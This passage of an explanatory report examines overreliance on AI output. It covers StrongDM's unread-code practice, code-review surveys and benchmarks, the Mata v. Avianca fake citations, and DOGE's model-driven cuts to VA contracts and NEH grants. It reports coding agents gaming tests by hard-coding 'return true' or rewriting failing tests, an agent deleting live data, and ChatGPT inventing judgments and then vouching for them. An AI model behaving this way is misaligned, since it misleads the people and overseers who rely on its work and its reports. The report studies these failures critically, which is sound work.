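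Backups limit how much data is permanently lost in a deletion, but only if the agent can't delete them too and someone knows that they exist and work. Lemkin's rollback was available the whole time, and he nearly didn't try it. More frequent backups also reduce the loss. If a rental business takes 400 bookings spread evenly over the day and backs up its data once a day, a deletion loses 200 bookings on average. With hourly backups, it loses about eight. Backups couldn't have recovered Amazon's 120,000 lost orders, because customers never placed them.

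The most promising safeguard against the wiki advice was review by a second engineer who tested the change or knew the system. Even if both engineers had believed the wiki, Amazon could have limited the damage by applying the change to a small share of shoppers first and watching for errors.

Restricting an agent's access can also replace one failure with another, overreliance. Replit's agent can no longer edit live records, but its users can still turn on editing and do it themselves. If the agent tells a user which rows to delete and the user deletes them without checking, the data is still lost.

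## A software team that does not review its code by hand

After its outages, Amazon asked engineers for more review of important changes. By contrast, a team at StrongDM, whose software controls access to other companies' systems, forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's chief technology officer, published these as the team's two main rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. People on the team specify what a program should do, coding agents write it, and the team uses automated tests to determine whether it works.

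A team that does not read its code is not necessarily overreliant, because a check can reveal an error without anyone reading the code. It would always be overreliant only if "sufficient oversight" in OWASP's first definition required reading. A team with a lot of generated code may have no practical alternative to such checks. If agents write 15,000 lines a week and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reading everything takes 50 hours a week.

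### What takes the place of reading

The three-person team started in July 2025 and soon found that it couldn't get far without tests. When it added tests, the agents took shortcuts to pass them. One was "return true", an instruction that makes a function give the same result, true, for every input. Suppose a function checks whether a user may open a file, and its test covers only users who may. A function that always returns true passes this test but lets anyone open the file. An agent that can edit the tests can instead rewrite a failing test to match the code.

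The team's answer was to write *scenarios*, which describe how someone would use the finished program from beginning to end. In a typical scenario, a new employee might ask for access to a spreadsheet, get a manager's approval and open it. StrongDM often stores the scenarios away from the code so that the coding agents can't tailor the program to them. The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but very effective.

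StrongDM's programs have to work with services such as Slack, where employees exchange messages, and Okta, which manages their logins. Thousands of tests on the real services would exceed usage limits, and some could do damage. The team therefore had agents build imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The agents worked mainly from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, also required them to work with the popular public code libraries for connecting to the real services. Simulated employees now run through thousands of scenarios an hour.

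A language model judges the results, and the team calculates what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs

If 985 runs out of 1,000 go well, satisfaction is 98.5%. StrongDM prefers a fraction to pass or fail because many of its programs contain language models and so don't behave identically every time. But the fraction gives every failure the same weight, so 15 slow replies lower it as much as 15 runs that let a stranger read the payroll. McCarthy doesn't say what score a program needs before release.

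Running the software many times lets the team estimate a limit on its failure rate, which a reviewer could not do by reading the code. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. That limit applies only to the kinds of use in the scenarios, though, and repeating the same few scenarios 3,000 times does not produce independent runs.

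### Objections and replies

Tests can miss whatever nobody thought to specify. This matters especially for StrongDM, because an employee who gets access to too many files will be satisfied. The exposed to-do app had the same problem, since its owner saw a normal screen while strangers could read everyone's tasks. StrongDM could write scenarios in which the program should turn away an intruder, and rehearse these attacks safely on its imitation services, but someone still has to think of the intruder. A person reading the code might notice a missing check that no scenario mentions, but people can miss such checks too. Professional developers worked on all 44 programs in the Copilot experiment, and none of the programs checked the server's name.

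Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that models that write code and models that judge it can have the same blind spots. Hiding the scenarios prevents an agent from copying the answers, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding. Suppose a coding agent writes a program on the false assumption that deactivating an Okta account also ends the user's open sessions. If the agent that built the imitation of Okta made the same mistake, the program will pass every scenario and leave dismissed employees logged in. Taylor's use of public libraries reduces this risk because people outside StrongDM wrote them for the real service, but it can't reveal errors in the imitation of features that the libraries never use.

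The Stanford critique also raises the question of who is liable when an access system fails because of code that no person saw, and names the engineers, the model's supplier and the company that sold the product as candidates. Customers' contracts may not help them much, because they often contain the same disclaimers that companies wrote for software that people had read. One reply is that responsibility need not depend on who read the code. StrongDM chose the method and sells the result, and the tribunal in Moffatt's case held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without asking who had written each answer. That reply is less useful when the software needs repair. If customers can't log in and nobody on the team knows the code, the engineers have to rely on the same kind of agent that made the mistake to find it.

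Critics can understate how much people do at StrongDM. According to the Stanford critique, no human wrote the test that validated a given output, but the team's engineers curate the scenarios. They review what the program should do instead of how it does it.

The method may be too expensive for most companies. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. Willison called the rule against reading code "clear insanity", but thought it deserved close attention because a security company had adopted it.

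The method is a plausible way to verify code, but no one has published its error rate. Neither McCarthy nor Willison reports how many faults customers found after release. Willison saw working demonstrations, which show that the agents can build such programs but not how often the programs give the wrong person access.

### How much other developers trust and check

StrongDM's rule is far from ordinary practice. At Google, models generate 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. The 88% figure does not measure how many changes were reviewed, since a developer can steer an agent by rewording a request without reading any code,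 and a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to change.

The most quoted survey comes from Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work. Sonar reports that 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. That figure includes everyone who chose anything other than "completely agree" when asked whether they trusted it, including any who somewhat agreed.

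The survey also found that 48% completely agreed that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (adding it to the project's records). The other 52% include people who somewhat agreed, and 95% of respondents said they spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. Sonar (2026) headlined its press release "Only 48% Verify It", but the survey supports a milder conclusion, that about half of developers admit to sometimes skipping the check. It doesn't show how risky the unchecked code was.

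Of the respondents, 38% said reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about trust, fewer than half of the 30,903 who took part.

| Trust in AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
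| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow, which sells data and services for AI systems, combines the answers that express some trust into a total of 87% and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is unreliable because the answer options changed. In 2025, 46% of developers said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Someone who trusts only what they can easily verify might well have given that answer.

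Sonar's 48% figure describes what developers say they do, while Stack Overflow's 48% describes the conditions under which they trust a tool. Trust that depends on easy verification is close to what Lee and See would call calibrated, provided the person does verify.

Most developers also limit where they use AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI mainly use it to generate code in areas they know, and only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

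### What repositories record about review

On GitHub, a programmer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, which others can discuss before somebody merges it into the project. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed public projects over time. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no recorded human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for changes that people wrote. Developers in these projects were moving away from StrongDM's approach.

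For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, since the developer didn't write the code but did decide what it should do and may want it finished.

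*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews for 71% of agent-written pull requests, but in 58% of those cases only AI agents had done the reviewing. A person took part in the other 42%, so only about 30% of all agent-written pull requests had a recorded human review. Agarwal and colleagues' figures, which come from a different sample, imply a rate of about 86% for merged agent-written pull requests. The true rate could be well above 30%, because people can read code without leaving a record. However, some recorded activity is less than a review, since about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on pull requests from people.

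Even when a person takes part, the code often goes in unchanged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from agents and found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed a reviewer's feedback or a person's edits. The rest may have been sound, or nobody may have checked them closely enough to object. Rejections are also hard to interpret, because a third of them had no visible reason.

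Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were merged several times faster than people's and attracted less discussion per line. The time to merge includes waiting as well as reading, so a short time doesn't prove that the review was careless. Agents may also get simpler tasks.

The evidence on later defects is weaker. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites research in which projects with more participation in review had fewer defects after release. That is a correlation, and teams that review more may also test more. To find out whether unread code does more harm, researchers would need to compare failures after release between read and unread changes of similar size and importance. Sonar says users of its checking tool are 44% less likely to have outages from AI-generated code, but careful teams may be more likely to buy the tool.

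### How well models review code

A team that won't read its code can have another model review it. The best test of this is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, then gave AI reviewers the original changes that had introduced the bugs, without saying that anything was wrong. A reviewer got credit for finding a bug if one of its first five comments identified it.

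The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 changes from open-source projects. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. It took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per change. The best rate for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was 47.7% in February 2026, so the July figure for Opus 5 may already be out of date.

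The researchers also report that people and the best model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. But the researchers chose the bugs so that half came from each group, so the 50% doesn't measure human skill. The combined figure is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the rest. For a team whose reviewers caught only 20% of bugs before merging, the same calculation would give 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.642, or about 71%. The test also can't include bugs that nobody has found.

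Other tests give much lower results. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest systems found about a third of known defects, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that review agents identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The tests differ in their models, their bugs and what counts as a match, so a company can't assume that an AI reviewer will catch 72% of the bugs in its own code. In the Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft study, the rate fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, partly because fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines.

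*CR-Bench* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a reviewer either misses important defects or produces so many unhelpful comments that engineers stop wanting to use it. A team that counts only the bugs it catches will overlook the reviewer's false alarms.

The shared blind spots that worry StrongDM's critics do occur. In one test case from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because it relied on a code comment and the description of the change, which both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In another case, Opus 5 cited the faulty line as an example of correct code and looked for mistakes elsewhere in the file. Running the code under review might have exposed some of these errors, but it made up only 8% of the models' steps.

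Adding a different company's model doesn't necessarily help. When the researchers pooled three reviews from the same OpenAI model, the combined review caught an average of 60.8% of the bugs, up from 57.3% with a single review. Pooled reviews from three different models, one of them from Anthropic, caught 59.8%. The models may have missed many of the same bugs, or the agent that combined the reviews may have discarded good findings.

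A second check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose 20 changes in 1,000 are wrong and each of two checks catches 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8 errors remain on average. If both miss the same errors, six remain, and the second check catches nothing new. Scenario tests may complement an AI reviewer better than another reviewer would, because they run the program and don't depend on the comments in its code.

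### What each check catches

| Check | What it is good at catching | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line reading | Misunderstood requirements, needless changes, code that will be hard to maintain | Effects outside the changed lines; rare errors after hours of sound code |
| Automated tests | Behaviour that differs from what someone specified | Anything nobody specified |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns, in every line | Wrong rules that look like ordinary code |
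| Review by a second model | Severe bugs that are visible in the change | Bugs that depend on project knowledge or that a comment explains away |
| Gradual release | Failures that appear only in real use | Silent leaks and damage that nobody can undo |

Static analysis means inspecting code with a program that doesn't run it. It is inexpensive and consistent, but it finds only what its makers programmed it to detect. In the tests with proven security flaws, six scanners together missed almost all of the flaws.

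The online shop from earlier shows how the checks differ. A model deletes the column of delivery instructions, wrongly stating that nothing uses it. A reader who sees only the change may find nothing wrong, because the program that prints labels is in a different file. A static analyser that examines the whole project could find that program's reference to the missing column. A second model might search for the column's name, or it might accept the first model's statement that the column is unused. Running a scenario in which a courier prints a label would catch the mistake even if nobody had thought about columns.

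Gradual release would do little for that shop, because all customers share one database and the column disappears for everyone at once. It works better for a change to the checkout, where a company can send the new version to 1% of shoppers, watch for errors, and withdraw it if something breaks. If Amazon had caught its faulty delivery times at that stage, it might have lost 1,200 orders instead of 120,000. Gradual release limits the loss but does not verify the code before use, since those shoppers would already have used the faulty version. It also depends on a visible symptom, and a database that gives strangers everyone's records may produce no error messages.

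In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, human reviewers were better at finding hard-to-maintain code, while models were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. A team that replaces human reviewers with models may therefore release fewer serious bugs at first but have a program that is harder to repair later. StrongDM might answer that an agent will do the repairs and can work with untidy code, but its team is too new to have shown that over several years.

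### When unread code counts as verified

Code that nobody has read is verified if a check could have exposed the errors that matter before anyone used the program. Running the code is not enough, since "return true" runs without errors. The check must also test that the program refuses what it should, and the expected answers must not come from the agent that wrote the code. StrongDM's hidden scenarios can meet both conditions if they include intruders and someone has compared the imitation services with the real ones.

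A team also needs to measure how often its scenarios catch faults, just as it would need to with human reviewers. It could plant 100 faults in a copy of the program, including some that let unauthorized users in, and count how many the scenarios expose. Exposing 95 would give the team a reason to rely on the scenarios for faults of that kind, but if they expose only 40, releasing the program because of a 99% satisfaction score would be overreliance on the test.

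How good the check must be depends on the loss if it fails. The Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft researchers think that current evidence supports leaving people out only for small changes with minor consequences, and that an accountable person should make the final decision on the rest. StrongDM's software controls access to other companies' systems, so a fault in it could have serious consequences. StrongDM may have tests good enough to justify its rule, but customers can't tell from a satisfaction score alone. They would need to see which attacks the scenarios include and how many planted faults the tests missed.

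## Court filings and government decisions built on unchecked output

People can test code by running it, but they have to check a legal argument or a list of contracts to cancel against an outside source, such as the cited judgment or the contract itself. Lawyers have filed a model's text in court without this check, and US officials have used a model's labels to choose which payments to stop. The models had no power to file or cancel anything, so the issue is how far people trusted the output, not excessive agency.

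### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz had practiced for about 30 years, by his own account always in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine".

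In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), set out Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had suspended the time limit. Its response stated that this depended on the country's law, then supported his position without citing any cases. He told it to "provide case law in support", then to "show me more cases". In the prompts Castel quotes, Schwartz never asked whether courts had ruled the other way. ChatGPT supplied case names, citations and excerpts, and Schwartz used them in a filing on 1 March.

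Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar but looked up none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz.

Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find several of them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts, which LoDuca filed with a statement that they might be incomplete because they contained only what an unnamed "online database" made available. On 25 May, Schwartz admitted for the first time that ChatGPT had written them.

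The invented judgments contained signs that they were fake. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Its citation and docket number belong to other cases, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". But it names real judges and looks like a judgment, and Schwartz said such details had made the cases seem authentic.

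In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the mistake when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases. The fine was therefore at least as much for standing by the cases as for trusting ChatGPT.

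### Why asking the chatbot was not a check

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May he implied that the answers had reassured him before he gave the cases to the court. In June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the answers confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable.

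Whenever he asked, ChatGPT's answers were almost useless as a check. A check is useful only if its result tends to differ when the output is wrong. ChatGPT at that time didn't consult a legal database before it answered, but generated its reply from the same kind of statistical patterns that had produced the invented case.

Suppose a lawyer thinks a case has a 50% chance of being real and asks a chatbot, which answers "real" for 99% of real cases and 95% of invented ones. If it answers "real", the chance rises only to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.475), or about 51%. In the checking formula, d is only 5%, because asking the chatbot exposes one invented case in 20.

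Models can find some mistakes in their own work, as they did when researchers asked them to review insecure code, because the flaws are in the text of the code. They can't confirm that a judgment is real by rereading it, because nothing in its text proves that a court issued it. A newer chatbot that searches the web can help if it links to the judgment and the lawyer opens the link, since the lawyer is then checking the court's record instead of the chatbot's opinion.

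Schwartz told Castel that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it, though his testimony leaves unclear whether he did this before the first filing or the second. He also knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. When Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases either, he assumed that they were unpublished or hard to get.

If Schwartz believed that, he showed automation bias, because he trusted the machine over contrary evidence from two sources. But Castel did not accept that Schwartz still believed the cases were real after reading the court's orders in April, so by then Schwartz may have been hiding a mistake.

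Checking the citations was also cheap. If looking up a citation takes two minutes and a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, each lookup costs $10. With a $5,000 fine at stake, checking saves money on average if more than one citation in 500 is invented. If only one in ten invented citations is discovered, the threshold rises to one in 50. This calculation leaves out the harm to the client and the time that the other side and the court waste.

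### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). Earlier counts appear in Cottrill Research's *Real Life Examples of Risks Associated With AI Hallucinations* (2025), a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), *AI Hallucination Cases*, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

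| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | 154 | |
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | 1.6 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 4.1 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list grew fourteenfold in 16 months. Charlotin adds a case when he learns of the decision, which may be long after the filing. The growth could mean that there are more mistakes, that judges are more alert or that more people are sending him cases. It also can't show whether lawyers are getting more careless, because nobody knows how many filings people now draft with AI.

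*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. He leaves out mere allegations, except in some decisions where nobody confirmed that the party had used AI. He does not try to track every fake citation, so the database misses fakes that nobody notices and those that a lawyer withdraws before the judge rules on them. It also counts decisions, so *Mata* is one case although ChatGPT invented at least six judgments for it.

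In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) describes the database as a record of lawyers who were caught, but Charlotin's definition covers any party, including people who represent themselves, so the total should not be read as a count of lawyers alone. Lawyers are paid to know the law and trained to check it, while people without a lawyer may not know what a citation refers to and may have had no other source of legal help. US federal rules still require them to check, but a warning in a lawyers' newsletter won't reach them.

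### Why the mistake continues

Willison expected the publicity around *Mata* in 2023 to protect other lawyers from the same mistake, but two years later he called that expectation naive. Heavier penalties haven't stopped the mistake either. In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, the federal judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers in Alabama from the case and publicly reprimanded them over citations that ChatGPT had invented. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were enough, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite.

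One likely reason is that many more people use the tools. Suppose people draft 100,000 filings a year with AI, and one in 100, or 1,000 filings, cites an invented case that nobody looked up. If better models and more careful users cut the rate to one in 500 but the number of filings rises to a million, there will be 2,000 bad filings a year.

Better models may also weaken the habit of checking. A lawyer who has looked up 200 citations and found no errors may skip the next lookup even if it is still worth the time.

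The errors may also become harder to catch. *Varghese* cited some real judgments that did not contain the words it quoted from them. Searching for the case name would not reveal this, just as finding a package in a registry doesn't show that it is the right package. The lawyer has to read the judgment. If that takes 20 minutes, the check costs $100, which is less than the expected loss from a $5,000 fine only if more than one citation in 50 is wrong.

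In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, they explained that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT and a clerk in Wingate's had used the AI tool Perplexity. Both offices usually reviewed drafts to catch such errors, but nothing prevented staff from publishing these two without review.

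An automated check would depend less on someone suspecting an error. Charlotin offers a program, Pelaikan, that looks for invented references and is free for three documents a month, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*. A court that ran such a program on every filing and draft order would check them all, including those their writers felt sure of. Someone would still have to read the real judgments to find misquotations that the program missed.

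### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, officials turned to Sahil Lavingia, a programmer with the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) who had no experience in health care or government. ProPublica (2025) obtained his code and the list of contracts it flagged. Lavingia started on 17 March and finished the first version the next day, and AI wrote some of the code. The program labelled contracts that the VA could do without as "munchable".

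It gave an OpenAI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said the VA's contract limited him to an older model that couldn't take more. The program then worked in two steps:

- The model extracted basic details such as the contract's number and total value. The prompt told it to write "Not found" if it couldn't find something, as emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE’s AI Cut Support for Veterans Care* shows.
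- The model read the same 10,000 characters again and decided whether the contract was munchable.

The second prompt told the model to spare "direct patient care" and to flag services several steps removed from it, as well as work that VA staff could easily do themselves. It also asked whether prices were reasonable. ProPublica points out that the model had no information about normal prices, how the VA works or which contracts the law requires.

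The results contained obvious mistakes. The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of $37.4 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the column would have seen the same figure about 1,100 times. The correct values were already in public databases.

The model also flagged internet service for VA offices, on the grounds that it was "multiple layers removed" from patient care. The opening of the prompt, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, instructed the model to spare computer infrastructure that directly supported care but did not specify what counted as direct support.

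In another case, the model wrote "not found" for every detail and still labeled the contract munchable, because it had no evidence that the work was essential. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, and its full text described the lifts as critical safety devices. Lavingia could have prevented this kind of mistake with a line of code that sent any contract with missing details to a person.

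ProPublica found that the prompt's corrections for past errors all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. If a team corrects only a model's failures to flag contracts, the model will tend to flag more contracts that the agency needs.

Lavingia admitted the mistakes and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said VA staff later corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and he called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia wrote in his diary that DOGE had no direct authority, according to Werd I/O's *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary*.

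Little is known about how well the VA's reviewers checked the list. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes got only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. However, those accounts concern reviews from before Lavingia wrote his program. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of the list he gave the VA, which may have influenced the reviewers, but many people at the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

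The cancellations don't settle the question either. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 in total. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts had been cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. If the VA had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, on average about 16 of them would have been flagged. The true overlap may be much larger, because the VA hasn't published a full list of cancelled contracts.

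The program's output was clearly unreliable, but it hasn't been proven that anyone relied on it too much. To determine that, an investigator would need to know what the reviewers saw and how many flagged contracts they decided to keep. ProPublica reports that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

### Grants of the National Endowment for the Humanities

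Much more is known about how DOGE staff used ChatGPT at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds work in subjects such as history and literature. In April 2025 they cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholars' and writers' associations sued, and the lawsuit produced emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes what happened.

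President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated the connection between Biden administration grants and DEI as high, medium, low or none. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then looked for more grants to cancel. Neither had previous experience in government or with grants.

Fox pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and then giving an explanation. The exhibit list in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026) shows that he submitted 1,162 descriptions. He didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

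The words "at all" set a very low threshold, because almost any project in the humanities has some connection to culture or identity. The reasons ChatGPT gave were also often weak.

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason for answering "Yes" |
|---|---|
| A pavilion for a whale skeleton at a whaling museum | It would create an inclusive experience |
| Restoring Albany's oldest Dutch colonial building | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
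| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Digitising broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city regulations | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |

The reason for the plastics grant was also almost 180 characters long, well over the limit in the prompt. Other answers were easier to defend. A documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust concerns a persecuted minority, and some people would associate that with DEI. Because Fox never defined DEI, nobody can calculate an error rate. ChatGPT may have answered some questions correctly as Fox worded them, since a project can "relate at all" to DEI without promoting it.

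Fox and Cavanaugh read the short descriptions but not the applications or the projects' websites. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the spreadsheet without being told that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox then sent the termination notices with McDonald's name at the bottom.

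Unlike the opinions LoDuca signed, these lists got a second reading from McDonald, who noticed mistakes but had no real power to correct them.

There is good evidence that Fox and Cavanaugh accepted ChatGPT's answers uncritically. McMahon found no sign that they had seriously reviewed the reasons. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared a grant as a result.

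But trust in ChatGPT may not explain the cancellations. McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate", and DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40. McDonald's email also suggests that the lists included projects that the spreadsheet did not connect to DEI. People who trusted ChatGPT to sort the grants would have kept those. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT's answer about the Holocaust documentary. He and Cavanaugh may have wanted reasons for decisions they had already made, in which case a more accurate model would have saved few grants.

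McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had responded to this by generating reasons that would satisfy the user. That is possible, but the prompt's low threshold alone could have produced the same answers.

The government argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the labels. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She pointed out that every lawyer who had filed invented cases could have said "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" too.

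On 7 May 2026 the judge ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia (2026). The government must withdraw its termination letters but doesn't have to pay the grants immediately, according to RSN's *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. In November the Supreme Court rejected a separate case about DEI-related cuts to research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026).

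Under the NEH ruling, officials are responsible for a model's output when they adopt it. The ruling leaves open how carefully they must check that output, because the cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had labelled every grant correctly.

### What the law asks of the human

Under Rule 11, which is much older than ChatGPT, anyone who presents a filing in a US federal court, with or without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule applies however the person produced the text, and Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. The rule suits court filings because the person who files a citation can look it up.

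The European Union's AI Act regulates the tool as well as the user. Article 14 requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names and describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and McDonald did not have that authority.

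When the EU passed the Act in 2024, Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in an annex to the Act. Those uses include helping judges research the law and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Sorting suppliers' contracts isn't among them, so a European agency could probably use a program like Lavingia's without having to comply with Article 14.

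Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, as Skitka's flight experiment showed. A supplier might add a warning about the bias and a button to override the system, but the reviewer may lack both the time and the evidence to know when to press it.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people generally can't do what these policies expect. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a poor tool look safe enough to use and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person who was supposed to catch them. Green proposes that agencies first show with evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that their form of oversight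 works, and then submit both to public review.

An imperfect reviewer is better than none if the agency would have used the program anyway. If the program wrongly flags 20 essential contracts and reviewers catch six of the mistakes, the agency cancels 14 instead of 20. But if the agency adopted the program only because it could promise human review, the fair comparison is with the number of essential contracts its staff would have cancelled without the program.

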